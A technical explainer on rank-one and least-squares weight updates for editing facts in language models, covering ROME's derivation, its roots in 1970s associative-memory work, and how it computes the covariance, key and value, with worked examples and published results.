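# Rank-one and least-squares weight updates for editing facts in language models

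## How a language model recalls a fact, and what it means to edit one

Knowledge editing means changing what a language model outputs about a particular fact, usually by altering some of its weights (the numbers set during training) and leaving the rest alone. Locate-then-edit methods first find the part of the model that recalls the fact, then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes one matrix in one layer, using a formula instead of a training run to calculate the change.

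### The running vector and the MLP layer

A GPT-style language model takes in a text and puts out a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Each token of the text starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then works on these vectors. Every block holds an attention layer and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feed-forward layer"), and both add their output to the token's vector without overwriting what was there:

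h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's vector after block l, a⁽ˡ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the MLP output. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) describes it as the main pathway carrying the model's internal representation from layer to layer. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

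Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, and in GPT models it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the vector at "Needle" can therefore draw on "The" and "Space" but not on the later words, which call for a city. The information the model retrieves at that position is thus about the Space Needle in general.

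The MLP layer, by contrast, works on each token separately. Without the bias terms, which papers on editing commonly omit, it computes

MLP(x) = W_proj σ(W_fc x)

where x is the running vector plus the block's attention output, rescaled to a standard size. The matrix W_fc expands x into a longer vector. The function σ then acts on each entry of that vector by itself: in GPT-2 it is a variant of a function called GELU, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, which passes large positive entries almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to about zero. Finally W_proj, the down-projection matrix, brings the result back to the original length, ready for adding to the running vector. This is the matrix that ROME changes, and a plain W will stand for it in what follows.

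Meng and colleagues tested ROME mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, lists 48 layers and a running vector of 1,600 numbers for this model. The MLP expands that vector to 6,400 numbers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this fourfold expansion is the usual choice.

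| Object | Size in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| Running vector, and MLP input x | 1,600 numbers |
| W_fc | 6,400 × 1,600 |
| Expanded vector σ(W_fc x), the "key" | 6,400 numbers |
| W_proj, or W | 1,600 × 6,400 |
| MLP output, the "value" | 1,600 numbers |

So W has 10.24 million entries, about 0.7% of the model's 1.5 billion weights. The MLP matrices of all 48 layers together make up nearly two thirds of the model. GPT-2 XL is very small by 2026 standards, but Benz and colleagues chose it for their case studies because it runs on most hardware and interpretability researchers commonly use it.

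### The layer as a memory

The words "key" and "value" in the table come from comparing the MLP layer to a lookup memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced this comparison, treating each of the layer's inner neurons as one memory cell. In this view, a GPT-2 XL layer has 6,400 cells. Each cell has a row of W_fc that responds to some pattern in the input, and a column of W_proj that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that response.

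ROME rests on a coarser view of the same layer. Meng and colleagues treat the whole expanded vector as a single key and the whole output as a single value:

k = σ(W_fc x),  v = Wk

Benz and colleagues call this the per-layer interpretation and point out that it allows infinitely many keys, since any vector of 6,400 numbers can serve as one. (The keys and values in attention layers are unrelated.) This coarser view makes the relation between key and value linear. The nonlinear function σ is applied in computing the key, so the value is just the key multiplied by one matrix, and linear algebra has exact tools for that. *MuEdit* (2026) keeps these definitions and extends them to the gated MLPs of newer models, where the key is computed slightly differently but W still maps it to the value.

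Evidence that a trained model uses its MLP layers to look up facts has to come from experiments on running models. None of the above is such evidence, since any matrix maps vectors to vectors.

### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, ran such experiments on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. For each model, they collected about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see how this affected its predictions.

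They first blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the subject's name, in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). When the window was in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the question, reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. Information about the question therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

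Geva and colleagues examined what information the model holds at the subject's last token by converting the running vector there into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its final block. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, with common words removed. The share approached half in the intermediate and upper layers. It was much lower for the tokens' starting vectors (in GPT-2 XL, even the best token of a name averaged only about 19%), so the model's layers must add most of the information. The researchers switched off attention outputs and MLP outputs in turn, and identified the early MLP layers as the main source.

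On this account, the MLP layers add associations with the Space Needle, presumably including Seattle, to the running vector at "Needle". The words "is located in the city of" shape the vector at the end of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses that final vector to extract the matching association from the vector at "Needle", and the model outputs "Seattle".

This account is good but incomplete. Geva and colleagues saw attention do the extraction in only about 70% of predictions. They also found that the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that do the extracting often encode subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so part of a fact could be stored outside the MLP layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that both attention and MLP modules take part in the extraction in multilingual models.

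*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which trained a separate network to produce weight changes, generally got better results from editing MLP weights than attention weights. It suggests that this may be because MLP layers store concepts, or simply because they contain most of the weights, which would give an editor more weights to change wherever the facts are stored. A successful MLP edit does not by itself show which explanation is right.

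### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers who study editing represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, here with Paris. The prompt states the subject and relation, and the model should output the object next.

A false edit, such as moving the Space Needle to Paris, can test a method better than a true update, because the model may already have given the true new answer a fair probability. Meng and colleagues therefore chose falsehoods that started with low probability, so that a successful edit had to change the model's output substantially. Real facts do go out of date all the time, and some work uses real updates. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), for example, uses an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum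 the president of Mexico.

Three criteria decide whether it has done so.

- **Efficacy:** the edited model answers "Paris" to the prompt that defined the edit.
- **Generalization:** it also answers "Paris" when the same question comes in other words.
- **Specificity:** its other answers stay as they were, including those about closely related subjects, such as other landmarks that really are in Seattle.

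The names for these three ideas vary between papers. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) uses reliability, generalizability and locality, while Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that an edit should change few of the model's weights. "Answers" is also ambiguous. It can mean that "Paris" is the most probable next token, or only that "Paris" has become more probable than "Seattle". A model can pass the weaker test even if its most probable next token is a third word.

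The triple is a narrow idea of a fact. It runs in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from "The Space Needle is in Seattle." The three criteria also don't test whether the edited model now puts the Space Needle in France.

### Why compute the change

The obvious way to make a model say "Paris" is to train it on the new sentence, adjusting the weights in small steps until the probability of "Paris" is high enough. But the training objective includes only the new sentence, so it does nothing to preserve other facts. When Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-J this way, the new object became more probable than the old one every time, but the model then failed on nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. Limiting how far each weight could move protected the neighbours much better, but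 the edit then often failed on paraphrases.

A computed edit starts from an objective that explicitly includes the other facts. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide this objective into preservation and memorization. Preservation means that the matrix should still give its old outputs for a large sample of existing keys, and memorization means that it should give the new value for the edited key. Following earlier practice, they collect the sample by running Wikipedia articles through the model.

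These demands conflict. Each row of W has 6,400 adjustable numbers, so with more than 6,400 keys, no matrix can in general map them all to arbitrary values. The standard compromise is **least squares**, which picks the matrix with the smallest sum of squared errors. In the simplest case, W is a single number w, which might need to turn the key 1 into 2 and the key 2 into 5. No w does both. The least-squares choice is w = (1·2 + 2·5) / (1² + 2²) = 2.4, which gives 2.4 instead of 2 and 4.8 instead of 5.

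That line is also a **closed form**, meaning that a fixed sequence of sums, products and a division gives the answer, with no trial steps, no step size to tune and no decision about when to stop. For full matrices, the division becomes a matrix inverse. ROME adds the condition that the new key must produce its new value exactly, so the least-squares compromise applies only to the old pairs.

The formula requires no training of the model's weights, but two of its inputs take computation to obtain. ROME finds the new value vector by a step-by-step search that leaves the weights unchanged. Collecting the sample of existing keys also takes time, though it is needed only once per layer. Gupta and colleagues put the established procedure, which uses 44 million tokens, at about an hour and a half for one layer of GPT-2 XL on a single GPU. Far fewer tokens apparently suffice, since keys from about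 12,800 tokens gave nearly identical editing results and took seconds to gather.

The remaining term is **rank one**. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. With the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 0, 3), the product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

In GPT-2 XL, a column of 1,600 numbers and a row of 6,400 determine a change to all 10.24 million entries of W. The change need not be sparse or small. For any key, the change outputs the column multiplied by the key's overlap with the row, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the toy matrix, every output is therefore a multiple of (2, 1). The key (0, 5, 0) has no overlap with the row and gives (0, 0), and the key (1, 1, 0) has an overlap of 1 and gives (2, 1).

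For the Space Needle, the column is the difference between the value the layer produces now and the one that leads to "Paris", and the row determines how much of that difference is added for each key. The subject's own key should receive exactly the full difference. Any other key that overlaps with the row receives a share of it, even if that key is unrelated to the Space Needle.

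## From associative memories to the closed-form update, 1972 to 2022

ROME adds a column times a row to a matrix, a way of storing vectors that goes back to 1972. Researchers were then discussing holograms as a model of associative memory, because a holographic memory tolerates damage and finds an item by its association with another. Kohonen (1972) obtained the same properties from an ordinary matrix in *Correlation Matrix Memories*.

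### Storing pairs in a matrix

For every pair of a key k and a value v, Kohonen's rule adds the product vkᵀ to the matrix:

W = c (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)

Here c is a constant. Multiplying W by one of the stored keys, say k₁, gives

Wk₁ = c (k₁ᵀk₁) v₁ + c (k₂ᵀk₁) v₂ + …

The first term is the right value, up to a scale factor. The remaining terms, which Kohonen called crosstalk, add every other stored value in proportion to the overlap between its key and k₁. If the keys are orthogonal, all these overlaps are zero. If they also have the same length, a suitable c makes recall perfect.

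For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. If their values are 10 and 5 and c = 1, the matrix is 10·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (13, 4). The first key then gives 13 instead of 10, because the overlap adds 0.6 times the second key's value. The second key gives 11 instead of 5 for the same reason.

Kohonen showed that such a memory works even with many of its entries missing. In one simulation, he stored patterns of 140 elements in 4,000 randomly wired memory elements, compared with the 19,600 in a complete matrix. Given incomplete patterns as keys, the memory returned most of the stored originals.

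Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at the same kind of matrix from neurophysiology. In his model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. Presenting a stored pattern to the first group produces its partner in the second, plus noise from the other stored pairs. For recognising a stored pattern, Anderson calculated a signal-to-noise ratio of MN/K, with K stored patterns, N neurons in each group and M connections per neuron. This noise therefore interferes less in a larger network. The calculation assumes that the patterns are uncorrelated, but the keys in a trained language model may be correlated.

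### Least squares in place of a plain sum

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, trace the remedy for overlapping keys to later work by Kohonen, from 1973. The idea was to stop insisting on exact recall and accept the least-squares compromise. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values as the columns of V. The memory should then satisfy

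WK ≈ V

and the least-squares solution is W = VK⁺. The symbol K⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse of K, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, including those that are not square. When the matrix C = KKᵀ is invertible, the solution takes a more revealing form:

W = VKᵀC⁻¹

The product VKᵀ is Kohonen's 1972 sum with c = 1. Least squares multiplies that sum by C⁻¹, which corrects for the overlaps between keys. In the example above, the correction turns (13, 4) into (10, −1.25), which gives exactly 10 for the first key and 5 for the second.

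The correction is complete here because the two keys are linearly independent (neither is a multiple of the other) and have two entries each. A matrix that takes keys with N entries can hold up to N independent keys without error.

### One new pair in an image generator

Overwriting one pair in a memory that already holds many is a different problem. Bau and colleagues studied this problem in networks that generate images. They treated one layer of StyleGANv2, a generator with 30 million weights, as an associative memory. In a typical layer, each key is a list of 512 numbers describing one location in the image, and each value is a small patch of output features made up of 2,304 numbers.

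In one demonstration, a user pastes a hat onto one generated horse and marks the heads of four others. After the edit, the model generates hats on horses in many poses and sizes. The training images contained no horses with hats, so the edit did more than make an existing kind of image more common.

Bau and colleagues asked for a new matrix that maps k* exactly to v* and otherwise keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. They derived that the answer must have the form

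Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

where Λ is a column of numbers still to find. The row depends only on the edited key and on the general statistics of keys. The new value v* influences only the column. This is why an editor needs to compute C only once per layer.

An appendix to the paper gives a system of linear equations for Λ when the layer is purely linear. The image generator's layer applies nonlinear steps after the matrix, so the researchers searched for the change by gradient descent. In their main version, they trained the layer's weights towards v* and, every ten steps, removed any part of the change outside the permitted directions.

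Restricting the change in this way made a large difference. One test used a rank-one change to replace the domes of generated churches with trees and measured the results over 10,000 images. The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of the perceptual difference between two images, for the area outside the dome.

| What the edit could change | Dome pixels successfully changed | Unwanted change elsewhere |
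|---|---|---|
| One layer, in the direction C⁻¹k* | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| One layer, in any direction | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 10.16% | 0.31 |

The best comparison is between the first two rows, because both edits change the same single layer. The results were less one-sided for making faces smile. The restricted edit raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%, while the unrestricted edit of one layer raised it to 91% but caused over seven times as much unwanted change.

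A rank-one update also removed watermarks, which the church generator had learned from stock photographs. Before the edit, 1,000 generated images contained 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom, and afterwards they contained none. Switching off the 60 units most closely correlated with the watermark text instead left four at the bottom.

### Two ways to read an MLP layer

Meanwhile, researchers had begun to describe the MLP layers of language models as memories too, but neuron by neuron. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the layer's output is the sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each v is one neuron's column of W and each m is that neuron's activation. The same sum appears in the 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

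In the linear view behind ROME, the whole list of coefficients is one key. Both views describe the same multiplication, so measuring the layer's output cannot decide between them, but they lead to different edits. In the neuron view, an editor would look for a few neurons responsible for a fact and rewrite their values. Meng and colleagues mention an editor of this kind by Dai and colleagues, which writes the vector of the new object into selected rows of an MLP matrix in BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. In the linear view, a fact has no column of its own, so ROME can change all 6,400 columns of W in GPT-2 XL, each in proportion to the matching entry of C⁻¹k*.

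Meng and colleagues presented the linear view as a hypothesis and ROME as a test of it. The evidence comes from the edit's generalization and specificity, because the formula can install the new pair in any matrix, making it map k* to v*.

### Deriving the formula

In an MLP layer, no nonlinear step comes between W and the value. Λ then has a closed form, which Meng and colleagues derive in an appendix. The derivation begins with the matrix as it stands before the edit. Suppose W minimises the total squared error on the stored pairs:

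‖WK − V‖²

The double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) writes out the algebra for this step. The part of the error that is quadratic in W is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of WCWᵀ, and its derivative with respect to W is 2WC. That paper states the rule for any matrix in the place of C, but it needs a symmetric one, which KKᵀ always is. The remaining part that depends on W contributes −2VKᵀ. At the minimum the whole derivative is zero, so

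WC = VKᵀ  (1)

These are the normal equations of least squares. The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error, but under the condition

Ŵk* = v*  (2)

For GPT-2 XL this is 1,600 separate conditions, one for each entry of the value. The standard tool for minimising under conditions is a Lagrangian, which attaches an unknown multiplier to each condition and combines everything into one function. Λ is the column of these multipliers:

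L = ½‖ŴK − V‖² − Λᵀ(Ŵk* − v*)

The factor ½ only keeps a 2 out of the next line. Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ  (3)

This is equation (1) for the new matrix, with one extra term from the condition. Subtracting (1) from (3) removes VKᵀ:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ  (4)

The stored values have now disappeared from the problem. This is what makes the method practical, since nobody has a list of the values that a trained layer stores. An editor only needs the keys, and only in the summary form C. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the symmetry of C, gives the form that Bau and colleagues had found:

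Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ  (5)

It remains to find Λ. Inserting (5) into condition (2) gives

Wk* + Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) = v*

The expression in brackets is a single number. The difference v* − Wk* is the residual e, meaning what the old matrix still lacks. Dividing by the number gives Λ = e / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the complete change is

Δ = e(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying Δ by k* gives exactly e, as required. Multiplying C by a positive constant doesn't change Δ, because the constant cancels in the fraction. C can therefore be an average over sampled keys instead of a sum.

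### What the derivation assumes

Equation (1) holds only if the existing matrix is the least-squares optimum for the pairs it stores. Meng and colleagues state this as an assumption. *Knowledge in Superposition* also makes this assumption, as does *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the same formulas to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

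A trained matrix has no particular reason to satisfy it. Training reduces the whole model's error in predicting tokens, which is a different quantity from the recall error of one layer. If the assumption is false, VKᵀ − WC is some matrix G other than zero, and the subtraction leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = G + Λk*ᵀ

The best new matrix would then need a second change, GC⁻¹, which fits the old pairs better and does not depend on the new fact. This change would usually have a rank far above one, and the column Λ would also differ. ROME's formula would still install the new pair exactly, but the resulting matrix would no longer be the best fit to the old pairs.

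Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, avoid the problem by changing the objective. They ask the new matrix to reproduce the old matrix's present outputs, so that WK takes the place of V:

minimise ‖ŴK − WK‖² under the condition Ŵk* = v*

The old matrix has zero error on this objective, so it is optimal, and the same formula for Δ follows. The assumption about W is therefore unnecessary if we describe the edit more modestly, as preserving whatever the layer outputs now, including any mistakes. Bau and colleagues had opened their argument with a similar objective, the average squared change in the layer's output, before moving to stored pairs.

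The other assumption, that C is invertible, can't be avoided in the same way, but an editor can check it. C is a sum of products kkᵀ, one for each sampled key, and each product adds at most one new direction. For GPT-2 XL, C is invertible only if the sample contains at least 6,400 linearly independent keys. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli report that editors in practice use many more, so the condition always holds. Gupta, Lu and colleagues found a small sample of 12,800 tokens sufficient, and even that is twice the minimum.

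With too few keys, some direction u would be orthogonal to every sampled key. C would then have no inverse, and the formula would fail. If k* overlapped with u, the change euᵀ / (uᵀk*) would install the new pair without disturbing any sampled key, but only because the sample missed u. Other texts might well produce keys that overlap with u, and the edit would disturb those. A milder version of this problem can occur even when C is invertible. If the sample barely covers some direction, C⁻¹ is very large there, and the edit puts much of its change into that direction even though the sample gives little information about it.

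### A worked example in two dimensions

Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1), v* = (1, 3)

where diag(4, 1) means a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Four stored keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1) would produce this C.

At present W maps k* to (1, 1), so the residual is e = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). The inverse of C has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal, which gives C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1). The denominator is the overlap of this vector with k*, or 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Dividing gives the row (0.2, 0.8), and multiplying the column e by this row gives

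Δ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

The new matrix is Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]], and it maps (1, 1) to (1, 3) as required.

With the identity in place of C, the row becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the change becomes [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. This update also installs the new pair exactly, but it affects the stored keys differently, which shows what C contributes.

| | With C = diag(4, 1) | With the identity instead |
|---|---|---|
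| Disturbance of the key (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Disturbance of the key (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Total over the five stored keys, squared | 3.2 | 5 |
| Sum of squared changes to the weights | 2.72 | 2 |

The second output has to rise by 2 for the key (1, 1). Adding a and b to the two entries in the second row of W achieves this whenever a + b = 2. The change also disturbs the output for the key (1, 0) by a and the output for (0, 1) by b. With four keys equal to (1, 0) and one equal to (0, 1), the total squared disturbance is 4a² + b². The minimum is 3.2, at a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, compared with 5 for an even split.

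So C moves the change away from directions in which the stored keys have large components and towards those in which they have small ones. The last row of the table shows that this requires a larger change to the weights. Using the identity in place of C would minimise the change to W, whereas ROME minimises the change to W's outputs for the stored keys.

C protects the keys unevenly. The single key (0, 1) is less protected with C than without it, because the four others outweigh it. C reflects only how often and how strongly the sampled keys point in each direction, so a fact that rarely comes up in the sample gets little protection, however important it is to the model's users.

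In a real model C is not diagonal, since the entries of the keys vary together. A change of coordinates brings back the simple picture. Replace every key k with k′ = C^(−1/2)k, where C^(−1/2) is the matrix that gives C⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. Statisticians call this whitening, and Bau and colleagues use it in an appendix to combine several example keys into one direction. With C as an average over keys, the whitened keys are equally strong on average in every direction. The edit changes the output for a key k by

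Δk = e (k*′ᵀk′) / (k*′ᵀk*′)

This is Kohonen's 1972 rule applied to whitened keys, with the residual stored instead of the full value. In the example, whitening changes k* to (0.5, 1) and the stored key (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). Their dot product is 0.25, and the squared length of the whitened k* is 1.25, so the ratio is one fifth. Multiplying the residual, 2, by one fifth gives the 0.4 in the table.

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) likewise describes C⁻¹ as a whitening filter, and argues that the whitened keys of unrelated concepts are uncorrelated. It uses a simpler, identity-based approach to analyze edits that share a subject. But keys are uncorrelated only on average, so two particular keys can still overlap after whitening. When they do, Kohonen's crosstalk returns, and the stored key receives a share of e.

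## How ROME finds the key and the value, 2022

The formula for Δ uses a covariance C, a key k* and a value v*. Meng and colleagues obtain all three by running the model on text. To make GPT-2 XL's output place the Space Needle in Paris, they edit layer 18 as follows.

1. Run Wikipedia articles through the model, collect the layer's keys and compute C from them.
2. Run short texts that end in "The Space Needle" through the model and average the keys at "Needle". The average is k*.
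3. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at "Needle". This vector is v*.
4. Put C, k* and v* into the formula and add the resulting Δ to W.

The search for v* is the only optimization among these steps. The others consist of running the model forwards and doing arithmetic.

### The covariance

Meng and colleagues ran random articles from a May 2020 snapshot of Wikipedia through the model, cutting each one off at the longest length the model accepts. They kept the key at every token until they had 100,000 keys. Averaging the products kkᵀ over these keys gives C, which for GPT-2 XL is a 6,400 by 6,400 matrix with four times as many entries as W.

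The figure of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with the 44 million tokens that Gupta, Lu and colleagues give for the established procedure. They take their figure from MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, mentions "100,000 samples of Wikitext", collected as for ROME. The figures would agree if a sample were a passage averaging 440 tokens, but the 100,000 in the ROME paper explicitly refers to vectors.

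Either number is probably enough. Gupta, Lu and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum for an invertible C, or about 64,000 keys for GPT-2 XL. They tested smaller samples by making 1,000 single edits per model with a method equivalent to ROME when it edits one fact at a time. The table gives specificity, the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the model still assigns the old answer a higher probability than the new one.

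| Keys in the sample | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 49.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Twice the minimum | 63.6 | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| Ten times the minimum | 66.6 | 76.6 | 56.7 |
| 44 million | 65.6 | 77.6 | 59.0 |

At the minimum sample size, efficacy and generalization also fell to about 50%, so neither the old answer nor the new one was consistently more likely. This would be expected if C⁻¹ directs much of the change into directions that the sample barely covers. With twice the minimum, efficacy returned to at least 99.8% in every model. Specificity recovered almost completely in GPT-2 XL, but not in the larger models, and not at all in Llama 2. A small sample can therefore look adequate when the only check is whether the edit worked. The experiments did not test long sequences of edits or the models' general abilities.

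### The key

Attention only passes information forwards, so "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle opened in" have the same key at "Needle". But the key varies with the text before the subject.

To get a key that works in different contexts, Meng and colleagues put random prefixes xⱼ, which the model itself generates, in front of the subject s and average the results:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

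Their main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while their appendix describes 20, ten of them 5 tokens long and ten of them 10 tokens long. The appendix is probably right about the published experiments, since it gives the 20-prefix setup a score of 89.2, which is also ROME's score in the main results. This score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact, the paper's test set of false facts. The researchers also tried other sets of prefixes:

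| Prefixes | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.1 |
| Ten of 5 tokens, ten of 10 | 89.2 |
| Thirty of 5 tokens, thirty of 10 | 89.2 |
| Ten each of 5, 10 and 50 tokens | 89.3 |

Random prefixes add about three points, and using more or longer ones adds almost nothing. The search for v* uses the same prefixes, so some of the gain may come from a better value instead of a better key.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging the key. It compares 5,000 separate edits made with averaged keys to 5,000 made with keys from the bare prompt. On GPT-2 XL, averaging raised generalization from 88.7% to 95.8%, lowered efficacy from 99.7% to 99.0% and left specificity unchanged at about 76%. On GPT-J, generalization rose only from 97.0% to 99.1%. Both variants used a single kind of key throughout the formula. ROME's released code had mixed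 the two kinds, and as a result, editing certain facts severely damaged the model.

The row of the update follows directly from k*. In a version of the ROME code on Hugging Face, the file *compute u* multiplies the averaged key by C⁻¹ and scales the result to length 1. This scaling, like rescaling C, leaves Δ unchanged.

### The value

ROME finds v* by gradient descent on a single vector of 1,600 numbers, with all the model's weights fixed. At each step, a candidate z replaces the MLP output at "Needle" in layer 18, and the later layers run as usual. The gradient then shows how to adjust each of the 1,600 numbers to reduce the following loss:

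L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P_z(Paris | xⱼ + p) + λ D_KL(P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′))

Here P is the unedited model's probabilities, and P_z is its probabilities with z in place. The prompt p is "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and p′ is "The Space Needle is a".

The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more probable, from 4.6 at a probability of 1% to about 0.05 at 95%. It averages over the prefixes, so it stays high for a vector that produces "Paris" only when the prompt begins the text.

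On its own, this term would accept a vector that produces "Paris" after any mention of the Space Needle, whatever the question. The second term discourages this by comparing the model's predictions with and without z on a prompt about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

D_KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q log(Q/P)

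The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero if the distributions are identical. Suppose z raises the probability of "Paris" after "The Space Needle is a" from 0.1% to 10% and reduces the probabilities of all other tokens in proportion. The divergence is about 0.37. Meng and colleagues set λ to 100, so the penalty would be about 37, which is far more than the first term could gain.

They call the problem *essence drift*, meaning that the subject turns into a different kind of thing. The penalty reduces this drift but does not eliminate it. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as something Microsoft had used for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office". One short prompt also can't cover everything the model associates with a subject. A vector could leave the predictions after "The Space Needle is a" unchanged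 and still alter the model's outputs about the tower's height or architect. Several later methods change the loss to limit these unintended changes.

For GPT-2 XL, the paper gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number |
| Learning rate | 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0.0015 |
| KL weight λ | 100 |
| Maximum number of steps | 20 |
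| Early stop | when the loss reaches 0.05 |

With these numbers, the search stops early only if "Paris" has a probability of at least 95% (as a geometric mean over the prefixes) and the KL divergence is at most 0.0005.

In the Hugging Face version of the published code, the file *compute v* treats the candidate as the layer's original output plus a change, and caps the length of that change at a fixed multiple of the original output's length. If a step exceeds the cap, which the paper's appendix does not mention, the code shortens the change to fit. The same file implements weight decay as a penalty on the length of the change, divided by the squared length of the original output. It reads the KL weight and the cap from a separate settings file, which is worth checking first when reproducing a ROME result because its values may differ from those in the paper.

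### Installing the pair

The last step is a closed-form weight update that installs whatever vector v* the search returns, even if it is a poor one.

The search adjusts 1,600 numbers to satisfy one wording of one question plus one control prompt, and many different vectors could do that. Some will express "the Space Needle is in Paris" in a way that later layers can use for other wordings, while others will mainly raise the probability of the token "Paris" after this prompt. The loss does not distinguish between them because it includes no paraphrases.

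The paper's own results show some sign of such overfitting. On GPT-2 XL, the new object led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit, but by only 62.7 on paraphrases. The key could also contribute to this gap, since a paraphrase can change it by putting different words before the subject.

The length of the change matters as well as its direction. Every disturbed key receives a share of the residual, so halving the distance between the new value and the current output halves the side effects. This is a good reason to cap the length. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* caps it at three quarters of the running vector's length on GPT-J and three tenths on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

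Because k* is an average, it may not match the key of any actual text. The new matrix maps k* exactly to v*, but each prefixed text receives a share of the residual that depends on the whitened overlap between its key and k*. The overlap is linear in the key, so these shares average exactly 1 over the prefixes used, but individual texts and the bare prompt can get more or less than the full change. The search therefore evaluates v* under slightly better conditions than the finished edit provides, since it places the whole vector at "Needle" in every context.

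Meng and colleagues report that a ROME edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Networks trained to predict weight changes take about a tenth of a second per edit, but training them takes hours or days. For MEMIT on GPT-J, computing 10,000 value vectors took 6.54 hours, or 2.4 seconds each, while inserting all of them into the weights took 0.9 hours, which suggests that most of an edit's time is spent finding the value.

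### Later changes to the search

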